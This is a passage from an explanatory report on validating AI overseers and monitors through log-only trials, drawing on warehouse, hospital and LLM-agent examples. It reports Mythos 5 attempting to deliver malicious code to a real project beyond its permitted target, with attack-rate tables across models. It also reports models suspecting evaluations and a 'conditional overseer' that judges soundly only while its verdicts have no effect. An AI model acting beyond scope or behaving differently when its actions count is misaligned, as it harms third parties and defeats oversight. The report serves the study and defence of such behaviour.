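3. At decision 36, robot 5 arrives behind robot 22. The policy has rarely had to route around a stationary robot and proposes a tight turn.
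4. The overseer has never scored a queue at this junction. It objects to the turn, and then to the next two proposals.

The log has no record of this queue because the robots kept moving during the trial. The policy's choices at decision 36 and the overseer's verdicts on them are both untested. Refusals may also lead to more refusals if the overseer tends to object to crowded junctions, since each one leaves another robot standing. The critic that Vasudev and colleagues tested caused a similar chain of interventions.

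Of the overseer's 400 objections in the trial, 310 came after an earlier one in the same episode. If a retry gate had been in force, the robots might never have reached those 310 situations. The 15% precision was therefore calculated mostly from objections that might not arise after promotion.

The operator can calculate precision separately for the first objection in each episode, because a gate would not have changed anything before that point. If 36 of the 90 first objections were justified, their precision would be 40%, and the 310 later ones would account for only 24 of the 60 justified objections. The operator would then know how often the overseer's first refusal is right, but would still have to estimate the precision of later refusals from reruns or a live trial.

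### When a model is replaced

Zhao and colleagues gave a new model the recorded inputs and random seeds from 99 of an older model's episodes. The new model reproduced none of the episodes in full, whereas the older model reproduced all 99. The 95% interval for the share the new model would reproduce extends up to 3.7%, so replay could settle very few episodes at best.

A failure to reproduce episodes does not mean that the new model is more or less dangerous. An episode counts as reproduced only if every decision matches, which is unlikely in a long episode even for two similar models. If two routing policies had a 90% chance of agreeing on each decision, independently of the others, they would agree on every decision in only about one 50-decision episode in 200. When the researchers changed only the old model's numerical precision, it reproduced one of 99 episodes. Average rates of harm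 may stay the same after such a change, but the operator has to measure them again.

Those rates can also change a lot between versions. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise with internet access. In one run, the model tried to get malicious code into a real, unrelated software project. Its unsanctioned actions reached real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI (2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted.

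*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in 100 simulated exercises and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party. Each exercise had a permitted target and a summary of earlier failed attempts. The researchers also read the models' written reasoning to see why they held back in the other runs.

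| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason given for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

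The rate fell from 60% to 0.3% between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, but rose from 0% to 32% between OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. An operator with a year of logs from GPT-5.5 would have had no sign of that increase. Anthropic also replayed the real incident from one point in the transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these runs, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

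A new acting policy can also make an unchanged overseer look worse. Suppose the warehouse installs a better routing policy that makes 22 harmful moves in 50,000 decisions instead of about 110. If the overseer still catches 55% of harmful moves and objects to 0.7% of acceptable ones, it will catch 12 harmful moves and raise about 340 false alarms. Its precision falls from 15% to about 3%. This assumes the new policy's mistakes are as easy to spot as the old one's, but they may be harder.

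Replacing the overseer invalidates much less of the evidence. A log-only overseer had no effect on the recorded episodes, so they remain a fair sample of what the acting policy does. The operator can run the new overseer on the stored inputs and compare its verdicts with the reviewers' existing labels. Reviewers then have to judge only its objections to unlabelled moves, plus a fresh sample of approvals if the old one is too small.

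### When people watch less

Once an overseer can block actions, the people who watch the system may pay less attention. Human-factors researchers call this automation complacency. A log-only trial cannot measure it, because staff have no reason to rely on an overseer that cannot act. The effect could be large enough to cancel the benefit of letting the overseer block actions.

Suppose that warehouse staff spot 60% of harmful moves in time to prevent damage. Without an enforcing overseer, 44 of about 110 harmful moves cause damage. After promotion, the overseer blocks 60 of the 110. If staff stay equally alert, they catch 30 of the remaining 50, and 20 cause damage. If staff catch only 20% of the remaining moves, 40 cause damage, and most of the improvement is lost. If they catch less than 12%, there is more damage than there was without an enforcing overseer. The calculation assumes that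 every block prevents damage, and that staff are as good at spotting the moves the overseer misses as the moves it catches.

How far staff attention would fall at a particular site is unknown. Claude Code users accept permission prompts at a high rate, but this doesn't measure the drop because those users were still approving actions themselves. The operator can collect better evidence by recording every manual stop during the log-only period. If reviewers sample moves both before and after promotion, the operator can compare the share of harmful moves that staff caught in each period to see whether they became less watchful.

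### Why a clean log can leave the odds unchanged

The discussion so far has assumed that the overseer behaves the same way before and after promotion. A conditional overseer, C, gives sound verdicts only while they have no effect, whereas a trustworthy overseer, T, gives sound verdicts in both modes. Suppose that before the trial the operator considers T nine times as likely as C, perhaps because of how the supplier trained the model and what other tests found.

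Bayes' rule gives the odds after the operator has read the log:

P(T | log) / P(C | log) = [P(T) / P(C)] × [P(log | T) / P(log | C)]

The last factor compares how likely a trustworthy overseer and an untrustworthy one were to produce this log. If both were certain to produce a clean log, the factor is 1 and the odds stay at 9 to 1. Each further clean log also multiplies the odds by 1, so the probability that the overseer is trustworthy is still 90% after a million clean episodes.

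This holds even if the logs show the overseer making mistakes. If both overseers would make the same ordinary mistakes at the same rates, the factor is still 1. The log may show precisely how often the overseer raises false alarms, but it cannot help distinguish T from C.

The result changes if a conditional overseer sometimes gives a bad verdict during the trial. If it does so with probability ε in each episode, independently, the chance of n clean episodes is (1 − ε)ⁿ, and the odds become 9/(1 − ε)ⁿ to 1. The table assumes that a trustworthy overseer never gives a bad verdict and that reviewers notice every one that occurs.

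| Chance that C slips in an episode | Odds of T to C after 1,000 clean episodes | Probability of T |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9.1 to 1 | 90.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 24 to 1 | 96% |
| 1 in 100 | about 208,000 to 1 | over 99.999% |

A clean log is therefore strong evidence against a clumsy conditional overseer but almost no evidence against a consistent one. This is no reason to think conditional overseers are common. An operator who started with odds of 999 to 1 against would keep those odds, but their confidence would come from evidence other than the log.

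The acting policy raises a similar problem, because it might behave well only while it believes someone is assessing it. Its behaviour cannot depend on whether its actions count, since they take effect even in log-only mode. *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, notes that scheming is hard to train away partly because a scheming model can behave the same as one that isn't scheming.

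Models can produce identical records for different reasons, even when none of them is pretending. In AISI's simulations, neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 5.5 ever delivered an attack. When GPT-5.5 held back, it mainly cited practical barriers, whereas Opus 5.5 mainly reasoned that the attack was out of scope or harmful. A log that recorded only deliveries would have made them look equally safe. A more detailed log showed that GPT-5.5 sometimes developed and tested attacks, while Opus 5.5 never did.

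An overseer in log-only mode cannot act on its decisions, so a clean record may reflect that restriction rather than good judgement, particularly if promotion would let the overseer choose replacement actions as well as object.

### Do current models notice that someone is assessing them?

Some current models raise the possibility that they are being evaluated, and newer ones tend to do so more often. OpenAI reports that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of behavioural alignment tests. Järviniemi and colleagues looked for two kinds of suspicion in models' written reasoning during simulated exercises, and they report detailed figures.

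A model that suspects its surroundings are simulated might take actions it would avoid in the real world, so the test would overstate the danger. If the model suspects that the exercise is testing its alignment, meaning whether it acts as its developers and users intend, it might behave better than usual, and the test would understate the danger.

In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10% for each of the others. The tools were indeed simulated, but GPT-6 Astra still attempted to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, so noticing a simulation did not reliably make it cautious. It is unclear how often it would attempt this on the real internet.

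In just 2% of runs, Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test, but when asked afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time. Later Claude models attacked much less often but were far more likely to suspect an alignment test. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell whether the models had become better behaved or better at recognising the test. More runs of the same exercise wouldn't settle this, because both explanations predict fewer attacks.

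These figures come from the models' written reasoning, which may not reflect everything that influenced them. A model could respond to signs of a test without mentioning those signs.

The study also tested agents working on long cybersecurity tasks, not overseers returning short verdicts. Several current models in the study considered whether their situation was real, so an operator cannot rule out that an overseer built on one of them would too. The study does not show that any overseer has changed its verdicts because they were about to take effect.

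Another experiment in the same investigation is more relevant to overseers. The researchers took the summary that Mythos 5 was working from just before it submitted the malicious code and added evidence that the project's maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They then either let the model continue in a simulation or asked it directly whether the attack was in scope and would do harm.

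With about four added pieces of evidence, Mythos 5 usually answered that attacking would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs. All of the seven models in this experiment except Opus 5.5 often continued in situations where, when asked, they answered that continuing would cause harm. The result depended partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

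An overseer's task is more like the direct question than the long exercise. The finding is mildly encouraging for overseers that only approve or object, since a model that acts badly on a long task may still judge the same action correctly when asked about it. But it also means that good verdicts are weak evidence of how a model would act. If the warehouse overseer could take over and route the robots itself, a log of its objections would show little about how it would route them.

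### How far an operator can reduce the problem

Most errors aren't strategic, and many show up in a log, as the warehouse overseer's false alarms about aisle 6 did. The speaker in the FAR.AI talk said that current models don't really scheme, and that the research therefore used covert actions as an easier substitute. The talk is undated, so it is limited evidence about the newest models. On this view, a log-only trial is worth running even if it cannot exclude a conditional overseer, because it will reveal the most likely faults.

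But errors that aren't strategic can also escape notice. Mythos 5 rarely considered that it was in an alignment test, and Järviniemi and colleagues attribute its conduct to *motivated reasoning*, in which a model reaches conclusions that let it continue its task. They also cite a separate incident involving the same model. Anthropic found that a monitor reviewing the company's transcripts afterwards would probably not have flagged the behaviour, because the model's faulty reasoning seemed to justify it. Reviewers who rely on an agent's own account could make the same mistake when they label a log. A low rate of ordinary errors also doesn't show that a conditional overseer is unlikely, since T and C may make the same errors.

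Another option is not to tell the overseer which mode it is in. The software can send it the same instructions and input in both modes and decide separately whether to carry out the verdict. If the overseer cannot tell the modes apart, its verdicts cannot depend on which one it is in. This may be possible for some systems. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found that the models tested could not reliably distinguish simulated test runs from records of real deployment.

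An overseer that isn't told which mode it is in may still be able to infer it from its input. In log-only mode, the recent history will show that robot 14 entered aisle 6 after the overseer objected, whereas after promotion it will show that the robot waited. Removing the history would hide this difference, but it might also remove information the overseer needs to judge the next move. Models can also infer more about their surroundings than their operators intend. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes had worked out the organisation's name and the identity of one of its human operators, despite initial countermeasures.

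The operator can also enforce a small random share of the overseer's objections to get some evidence from decisions that take effect. If the software randomly chooses whether to enforce an objection only after the overseer has returned its verdict, that verdict cannot depend on whether the particular objection will be enforced. The verdicts that are only logged are then also evidence about the enforced ones.

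This approach gives no extra information about individual misses, because an approved action runs in either mode. Reviewers still have to sample the approvals. Some objections may be too risky to enforce at random, such as when stopping a robot halfway through a lift could make it drop its load. The overseer's behaviour in those cases would remain untested.

The share of objections enforced can also matter. Suppose a conditional overseer starts giving bad verdicts in 1% of decisions as soon as its verdicts have any chance of taking effect. If the operator enforces 1% of objections and reviewers check 300 randomly chosen verdicts without finding a bad one, the odds of T to C rise from 9 to 1 to about 180 to 1. But if the overseer would change only when most of its verdicts take effect, it behaves like a trustworthy one throughout this trial, and the odds stay at 9 to 1. Raising the share to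 10% or 50% would test more such overseers but also carry out more false alarms, and no share below 100% can test an overseer that changes only when every verdict takes effect.

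## What have hospitals learned from silent trials?

Hospitals have learned that models that did well on past records tend to do worse on live patients, sometimes because of faults in how data reaches the model. Medicine has the longest published record of log-only testing of AI. It suits this kind of testing because clinicians are already looking after each patient, so a new model can run alongside normal care without anyone relying on it, and hospitals already record what happens to patients.

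Most of these models predict an outcome or suggest a diagnosis, and a clinician, not a trained policy, is in control. Some lessons still apply to AI overseers, which also depend on live data feeds and need someone to decide whether their warnings were right. Other lessons do not apply because a clinician tries to prevent the harm that the model predicts, so treatment changes the outcomes in the log, whereas the warehouse policy continues regardless. After a successful silent trial, the hospital usually shows the model's output to a clinician, who can ignore it, so medical experience is a poor guide to what happens when an overseer can block actions by itself.

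### A kidney model and its image files

The kidney model in *The silent trial* is a well-documented failure. It uses ultrasound images of infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor drainage, to predict which kidneys have an obstruction that will need surgery. Its developers hoped to spare some infants invasive tests.

On past images, the model had an AUROC of 0.90, a measure of how well it ranked obstructed kidneys above unobstructed ones. At the chosen threshold, it flagged 92% of obstructed kidneys and cleared 69% of the others. From August to December 2020, a research team ran it on images of 523 kidneys from current clinic visits. The AUROC fell to 0.50, and the model flagged every kidney, so a check for missed cases alone would have found no errors.

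The researchers suspected three causes. The new patients were younger (35 weeks on average, compared with 61), right kidneys made up a larger share of the obstructed ones (42%, up from 36%), and the images looked different. Giving the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The image file format had a much larger effect. The original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, and using the same preparation steps for both had not removed the difference. When the researchers saved the prepared images as JPEGs and loaded them again, the AUROC rose to 0.85, or 0.84 without age and side.

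Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues (2025) suggest in *AI as an intervention* that reviewing differences between the two populations beforehand could have saved time and resources. Comparing file formats would have revealed the main fault, which a comparison of ages and kidney sides would have missed. An operator testing an AI overseer can make a similar check by running one recorded case through both the development software and the live software and comparing what reaches the model.

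The researchers then retrained the model on the original images and those from the first silent trial, and ran a second silent trial on 711 kidneys to confirm the repair on new images. The AUROC was 0.91, slightly better than on the original test. But the model now cleared only 54% of unobstructed kidneys while flagging 97% of obstructed ones. At those rates, only about one in five flagged kidneys was obstructed, which could not be seen from the AUROC alone.

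### Smaller falls in later trials

Later silent trials found smaller drops in performance, most of which had no single fixable cause. *DEPLOYR* covers 12 models at Stanford's hospitals, meant to cut wasteful testing by predicting, when a clinician orders a blood test, whether the result will be abnormal. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests a system of cooperating language-model agents that checks clinical notes for six side effects of cancer immunotherapy. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* (Rigny, Biggart and colleagues, 2026) covers a model at Great Ormond Street Hospital, a children's hospital in London. The model uses the first day's records to predict whether a heart patient will stay one to three days or more than three.

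| What the models predict or detect | Silent period | Measure | Past data | Live data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal blood tests (12 models) | January to February 2023 | AUROC | 0.67 to 0.88 | 0.60 to 0.85 |
| Length of stay | January to June 2024, 1,052 admissions | Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Current side effects of immunotherapy | May to July 2025, 884 notes | F1 | 0.92 | 0.72 |

All 12 Stanford models did worse on live patients than on past data, by one to eight percentage points, with a median of five. The researchers give three likely causes. Patients or medical practice may have changed since 2021, when the training data ended. Some information that seemed to be available in the research database was not available when the live model ran. And the software that matched live records to the training format was imperfect. The models did better when more of their inputs were present.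 The researchers recommend basing the final decision to deploy on results from the silent trial rather than from past data.

The immunotherapy system was scored by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Its scores on past and live notes are not exactly comparable, because the live score pools judgements about each side effect's severity, its cause and the clinician's certainty. But on past notes the system scored at least 0.92 on each of these, so the difference in measurement probably explains little of the fall. Gallifant and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to newer note templates, a wider range of cases and changes in how clinicians write. The developers had also tuned the system's instructions on only 26 notes, all from patients with lung inflammation. In the silent trial, the system's severity grades matched the human reviewer's in 62% of notes.

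This system resembles an AI overseer more closely than the others do. A language model reads a note and returns a verdict, which a reviewer can check against the same note without waiting for the patient's outcome. That check depends heavily on the reviewer's reliability. Two people labelled the first 102 notes and agreed closely, and one research assistant labelled the rest.

Gallifant and colleagues next ran a randomised trial with 17 research staff, who each labelled some notes with the system's help and others without it. With help, the median time per note fell from 428 to 242 seconds, and the share of notes with all six current severity grades correct rose from 19.4% to 25.9%. But the notes came from the past collection, on which the system had scored 0.92, not from the live stream. The benefit could be smaller on live notes, where staff would have more of the system's errors to catch.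 Staff also agreed with one another much more often when they had help, perhaps because they were anchoring on the same suggestions, but the trial could not show whether they were labelling more consistently or accepting the suggestions uncritically.

The length-of-stay model's error rate nearly doubled, from 12% on past data to 22% on live admissions, yet Rigny and colleagues describe the results as consistent with the earlier test. Whether a 22% error rate is acceptable depends on how the hospital would use the prediction, so the hospital should set the highest error rate it will accept before the silent period starts.

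Rigny and colleagues also report a 25-case pilot in intensive care, in which clinicians did see a model's output. The pilot used a different model, mainly to show clinicians similar past patients. Clinicians rated its usefulness at 4.23 out of 10 on the day of admission and 4.41 two weeks later. Rigny and colleagues regard a middling score as a good sign, since a very high one might mean that the model only confirmed what clinicians already knew. By that reasoning, it seems that only a very low score would have counted against the model.

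### When treatment makes a correct warning look false

A medical log doesn't show what would have happened if clinicians had acted on the model's output. It can also mislead about the model's accuracy, because clinicians often act on their own judgment. A model might correctly warn that a patient is about to deteriorate, while a nurse who cannot see the warning notices the same signs and treats the patient in time. The log would then show a warning followed by no deterioration, as it would for a false alarm.

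Suppose 100 patients on a ward would deteriorate without extra treatment (these numbers are invented). A silent model logs warnings for 80 of them and for 40 other patients who were never in danger. Clinicians, who can't see the warnings, rescue 50 of the 80 and 10 of the 20 that the model missed.

| | Without extra treatment | As recorded in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings | 120 | 120 |
| Warnings followed by deterioration | 80 | 30 |
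| Deteriorations without a warning | 20 | 10 |
| Precision | 67% | 25% |
| Recall | 80% | 75% |

The model's precision looks worse when clinicians are better at rescuing patients. Its measured recall can rise or fall, depending on whether clinicians more often rescue the patients it missed or the ones it flagged.

Tonekaboni, Morgenshtern and colleagues (2022), in *How to validate Machine Learning Models Prior to Deployment*, recognised this problem when they designed a silent trial for a 42-bed children's intensive care unit. Their model uses signals such as heart rate to estimate the risk that a patient will deteriorate. They note that some of its apparent false alarms on past data may have been emergencies that clinicians detected and prevented, and that the data did not label these interventions.

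The solution is to compare the model with an expert's judgement at the time instead of the later outcome. Medical trainees who are not responsible for the patient's care go to the bedside and scan a code to open the patient's record on a tablet. They enter their own estimate of the risk before the software shows them the model's, so the model can't influence their first estimate. They can then correct the model's latest estimate and write down why. The difference between a trainee's two estimates shows how much seeing the model's estimate changes a clinician's mind. The plan was to run this for six months with up to 1,200 patients.

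This method can also mislead, because it counts the model as wrong when the model detects a danger that the trainee overlooks. It would help to combine both sources of evidence by checking, wherever the trainee and the model disagree, what happened to the patient next and any treatment the patient received in between.

The same difficulty arises when the model under test judges another AI. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* (2026) describes it for emergency triage, where staff score how urgently each patient needs care. A patient with a severe score may get rapid treatment and avoid a bad outcome, so the score looks like a mistake. The researchers worked with past records and reduced the problem by allowing predictions to change only towards greater severity. They acknowledge that fully accounting for it would require a prospective study.

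An AI overseer has this problem whenever people can step in. If a warehouse worker stops robot 14 just after the overseer objects, there is no collision, and a reviewer who looks only at outcomes will record a false alarm. The operator should put objections followed by a manual stop in a separate category and judge them by what was known at the time.

Once clinicians can see the model's output, outcomes become even harder to interpret, because the warnings themselves now prompt treatment. The DEPLOYR researchers use the phrase "victims of their own success" for models that appear to fail because people acted on them. Looking only at untreated patients does not solve this, since clinicians mostly leave low-risk patients untreated. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, propose comparing untreated patients who have the same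 predicted risk, and looking for changes over time. For patients with a predicted risk of q, the bias from leaving out treated patients is

h(q) = E[Y(0) | q] − E[Y(0) | q, untreated],

where Y(0) is 1 if the patient would fall ill without extra treatment and 0 otherwise, and E is an average.

Suppose that 15% of untreated patients with a predicted risk of 20% fall ill in January, because clinicians have already treated those who looked sickest, and that 25% do in June. If the bias from this selection, h(q), is the same in both months, it cancels out when the analyst subtracts one rate from the other, and the ten-point rise shows a real change in the risk of patients who score 20%. The bias may change if clinicians begin to choose patients differently. The method also works if treatment depends only on the score and other recorded facts that the analysis takes into account. In either case,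 it loses power if clinicians treat nearly everyone with a high score, because few untreated patients remain to compare.

A silent trial avoids this second problem because the outcomes it records reflect what clinicians did without any influence from the model. These outcomes are worth keeping as a baseline, since the hospital cannot easily collect such data once clinicians start using the model.

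### What 75 silent trials measured

*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (Tikhomirov et al., *Nature Health*, 2026) covers 75 studies, selected from 891 articles found by searching three databases for work published from 2015 to 2025. The great majority reported technical measures such as AUROC, precision and recall. Far fewer reported checking the model's outputs against what was clinically true of the patients, and the thoroughness of those checks varied a lot. The studies also included relatively little about how clinicians would use the model or what patients and staff thought of it.

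A high AUROC is weak evidence unless someone has confirmed that the labels behind it are right. Labels may be wrong, for example, when patients have been treated. In Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), Tikhomirov adds that some trials used measures that weren't clinically useful, and others didn't report how the model performed in a clinical setting.

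Some of what the trials left out is easy to study during a silent period. The kidney team timed their software, which took under a minute per prediction, and surveyed families. They learned that patients did not understand how the model would be used in their care, and designed its interface with this in mind. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, list other uses for a silent period, including choosing risk thresholds, testing how the model fits into staff routines and checking whether it works equally well for different groups of local patients. Their article introduces CANAIRI, an international project that is writing guidance for silent trials. McCradden, who leads the project, would like hospitals to be required to run a silent trial before adopting any AI tool.

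### Can a silent trial replace a trial of patient outcomes?

A silent trial cannot show that a model improves patients' health, because nobody acts on its output. It can set a limit on the possible benefit. Schuler, Bhardwaj and Liu (2020), in *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction*, consider a model that makes one prediction per patient and triggers treatment when the risk is high. Let N be the number of bad outcomes recorded while no alerts were active, and TP the number that the model would have warned about. Let ρ be the risk with the triggered treatment divided by the risk without it, and assume that it is the same for everyone. With alerts switched on, the expected number of bad outcomes is

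N − (1 − ρ) × TP.

On the invented ward, N is 40 and TP is 30. If the treatment halves the risk, ρ is 0.5 and the alerts would prevent 15 deteriorations. If the treatment always works, ρ is 0 and the alerts would prevent 30. They could not prevent more, because an alert does nothing for the 10 patients the model missed, and clinicians rescued the 50 others unaided. The log therefore understates how well the model recognises danger, but its 30 recorded successes are the right starting point for estimating how much the alerts could add to existing care, assuming clinicians would stay as watchful as before.

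Schuler and colleagues point out that the limit may be far above the true benefit if most correct warnings concern patients who are already too ill to save. If a model makes repeated predictions, the silent record is also a poor guide to what would happen after a patient's first alert, just as the warehouse log is a poor guide to what would happen after a first refusal.

According to the review *High Time for Pathology AI* (2026), silent deployment can test a diagnostic model's accuracy, speed and reliability on incoming cases, but it cannot directly show whether the model reduces pathologists' workload or reporting time.

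Schuler and colleagues suggest measuring the effect on patients with a randomised trial in which alerts are active for one group and suppressed for the other. Hospitals can use the silent-mode software to suppress alerts for the control group, and the DEPLOYR system can already randomise in this way. Few products have reached this stage. HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization, clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026) reports a study of 1,357 AI devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration, which found that only three had evidence from evaluations of clinical effectiveness.

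Silent trials are useful because they find failures cheaply and without exposing patients to them. Stanford's five-week trial of 12 models cost less than $300 in cloud computing, and running the immunotherapy system on 884 notes cost about $18.50. Those figures exclude the staff who connect the data feeds and label the results, which can cost much more. But a randomised trial needs the same connections and adds the work of changing and monitoring care. If the kidney team had skipped the silent trial, clinicians in the next trial would have seen the model predict surgery for every kidney.

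A silent trial provides stronger evidence when a model fails than when it passes. The first kidney trial was enough to justify keeping that version away from patients, without measuring health outcomes. The second trial had much better scores, but it justified at most a further test in which clinicians could see the predictions.

Amsterdam UMC, a Dutch university hospital, plans to move from silent running to prospective validation and then to a randomised evaluation. *Cardiology hospital admission risk prediction* (2026) describes the hospital's model, which runs each morning on all the heart outpatients due that day and predicts whether each will die or have an unplanned hospital admission within two years. The hospital can check the data feeds within days, but it needs two years of follow-up to fully check the first morning's predictions.

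## What have log-only trials of AI safeguards and monitors found?

Log-only trials of AI safeguards have mostly found false alarms and faults in the software that connects an overseer to the system it watches. They have shown much less about what overseers miss. Far less has been published than on medical trials, and nearly all of it comes from the people who built the overseer. The most detailed account covers a small system whose overseer raised no alarms during the trial. The largest trial covers a month of traffic to a commercial language model, but its main result is how often the safeguard objected.

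### An observer that reads an agent's output

Wu's observer checks an LLM agent system that gathers material from many sources and sends digests and analyses to its user. In an earlier study of the same system, people reading the output discovered about 70% of the failures that raised no alarm, while more than 4,000 automated tests kept passing. The observer looks for the kind of failure Wu considers most dangerous, in which the system turns an internal error into fluent, false content. In one case, the system received an error page from a web service and used it as the basis for an analysis of a "platform crisis".

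The observer's first layer has five fixed rules, each drawn from past incidents. The rules check for error codes in text meant for the user, confident claims based on weak sources, exact phrases from earlier fabrications, forced analogies without an evidence label, and documents padded with repeated filler or empty headings. When a rule fires, an LLM judge reads the document. The judge must quote the document to support any accusation, and the software discards any quotation it cannot find there. Wu added this requirement after the observer read only the first 2,000 characters of an intact document, stopping mid-word, and reported that the document was cut off.

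Wu tested the rules offline on 14 documents. The rules flagged all six real past failures, none of four sound documents, and none of four failures of a kind they were not designed to catch, such as an invented conference acceptance. Wu wrote the rules from the six past failures, so catching them does not predict how well the rules would catch new ones. It does show that the rules work as written. Wu confirmed this by disabling the relevant rule for each failure and checking that the failure then got through. The other two results rest on four documents each, so the exact 95% interval for either flagging rate runs from 0 to 60%.

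These tests did not include the LLM judge. In normal use, the judge can do little to catch new kinds of failure because it reads a document only after a rule has fired.

Wu labelled 24 of the system's past failures and found that 16 had left no trace in any text sent to the user, for instance because a process had died silently. Even a perfect reader of the system's output would have missed those 16, and a random sample of the documents that the observer passed would not reveal them either. Of the other eight, three had left their evidence in the content that the observer reads, and five had done so partly.

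### Twenty-six days without an alarm

The observer raised a false alarm on its first live run, on 29 June 2026. The rule against repeated filler flagged a star-rating field shared by about ten sources, and would have flagged it again every day. Wu narrowed the rule the same day to count only repeated descriptive sentences, then reran the offline tests. The registered log-only period began the next day, so it covered only the repaired version. The observer raised no alarms in those 26 days, from 30 June to 25 July.

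Before reading the data from this period, Wu had set three conditions for promotion:

1. No recurring pattern of false alarms remains unfixed.
2. The observer has made at least one confirmed catch, or the period has passed without any alarms.
3. A day without alarms costs almost nothing in calls to a language model.

The observer met all three conditions, the second by raising no alarms, and Wu switched it to enforcing mode on 25 July. An observer with every rule disabled would also have met them, so the evidence that this one worked came instead from the offline tests and from the false alarm on the first day, which at least showed that one rule was reading live documents.

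Wu defends promoting a silent observer by arguing that waiting for it to catch something could go on indefinitely, and that changing one setting would reverse the decision. This argument is reasonable for an observer whose verdicts only lower a quality score and alert a person, but weaker for a gate that blocks actions, which could do damage before anyone changed the setting back.

The 26 days without an alarm put only a loose limit on how often the observer might raise one. By the rule of three, which gives an upper bound when no events have occurred, the daily rate is below about 11% with 95% confidence, or roughly one alarm every nine days. The true limit may be higher, because the calculation treats each day as independent and many of the same sources appear every day. The record also can't show whether the observer missed failures, since it would look the same if the observer had missed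 one every day.

Even if the observer worked perfectly, it was quite likely to flag nothing in 26 days. The three past incidents that it was fully able to detect occurred over about three months, or roughly one a month. At that rate, there is about a 40% chance of no such incident in 26 days, and an operator would need to wait about three months for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The wait could well be longer, because Wu had used the past incidents to strengthen the system's other defences.

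The first enforcing period again produced no alarms. It had 12 usable days instead of the intended 14, because one day fell on the changeover and the computer was off for another. With no alarms, precision is zero divided by zero, and Wu's analysis rules required it to be reported as undefined, not as a perfect score. The paper's summary says these rules were frozen before the enforcing period began, but the main text dates them to 31 July, several days after it began. Wu says nobody had read the data by then.

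By 5 October, the log held another 56 daily records from enforcing mode and still no alarms, although the system had been failing during those weeks. On 18 August, Wu read a routine nightly summary and noticed that it contained an invented credibility grade and overrated a social-media source. None of the observer's rules could have detected either error. Wu also noticed that nearly all the citations in the nightly summary came from a single month. The first fix only moved the problem to a different month, so Wu had to fix it again. A new automatic check followed each discovery.

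The log was therefore quiet partly because there were failures the observer could not detect, which Wu learned by reading the output. Wu did not read a random sample, so the reading shows that the observer missed failures but gives no estimate of how many.

### Faults in the record itself

Wu also kept an incident log for the observer, which had ten entries by the end of the study. The observer's ordinary operation alone revealed none of these incidents. Most were found through code audits, checks before promotion, or a person reading the observer's reports sceptically. Several would have misled anyone who relied on the observer's own log.

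| Fault | What the record would have suggested | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| For about two months, automated tests wrote invented failures into the live score history, about three a day | The system was failing when it was not | Collecting the data for the promotion decision |
| The program that started the observer never loaded the mode setting | The observer was enforcing when it was still only logging | Checking the switch before using it |
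| In enforcing mode, the software added verdicts to the list of problems after it had prepared the scoring instructions | Verdicts were affecting scores when they were not | An audit on the first enforcing day |

The unconnected switch caused no trouble during the log-only period because log-only mode was the default. An operator who changed the setting without checking that it had taken effect would have kept collecting log-only data under the wrong label.

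The scoring fault would have been harder to find from the log. Without an alarm, scores are the same whether or not enforcing mode works, so the log from the 12 days without alarms could not have shown the fault. An operator can test for it after switching modes by sending a document with a known error through the live system and checking that its score falls.

Other faults reduced how much the observer read. For five days, it scanned three disabled jobs while its daily runs reported success. In late September, an audit found that when a source ran more than once a day, the observer read only the last of that day's sections, and had done so from the start. The 26 clean days therefore covered less text than Wu had believed. A log-only record should therefore show how much material the overseer examined as well as what it concluded.

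The same audits found other checks in the system that reported no problems when they had failed. For example, a scan for leaked passwords and keys reported no leaks even when it had been unable to run. If the software records an overseer's failures to answer as approvals, an operator cannot count those failures.

The study covers only one system with one human operator, who worked with Anthropic's model Claude to build the observer, label the incidents and write the paper. Nobody independent checked the labels. Wu turned them into automated tests that fail when a rule disagrees with a label, but a wrong label would still pass if the rule had been written to match it.

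These weaknesses cast more doubt on the judgement that 16 of the 24 incidents were out of reach than on the faults in the table, which anyone can check in the published code. They also matter little for the trial's verdict counts, because there were no alarms for a biased reviewer to misjudge.

### A month of traffic through a jailbreak safeguard

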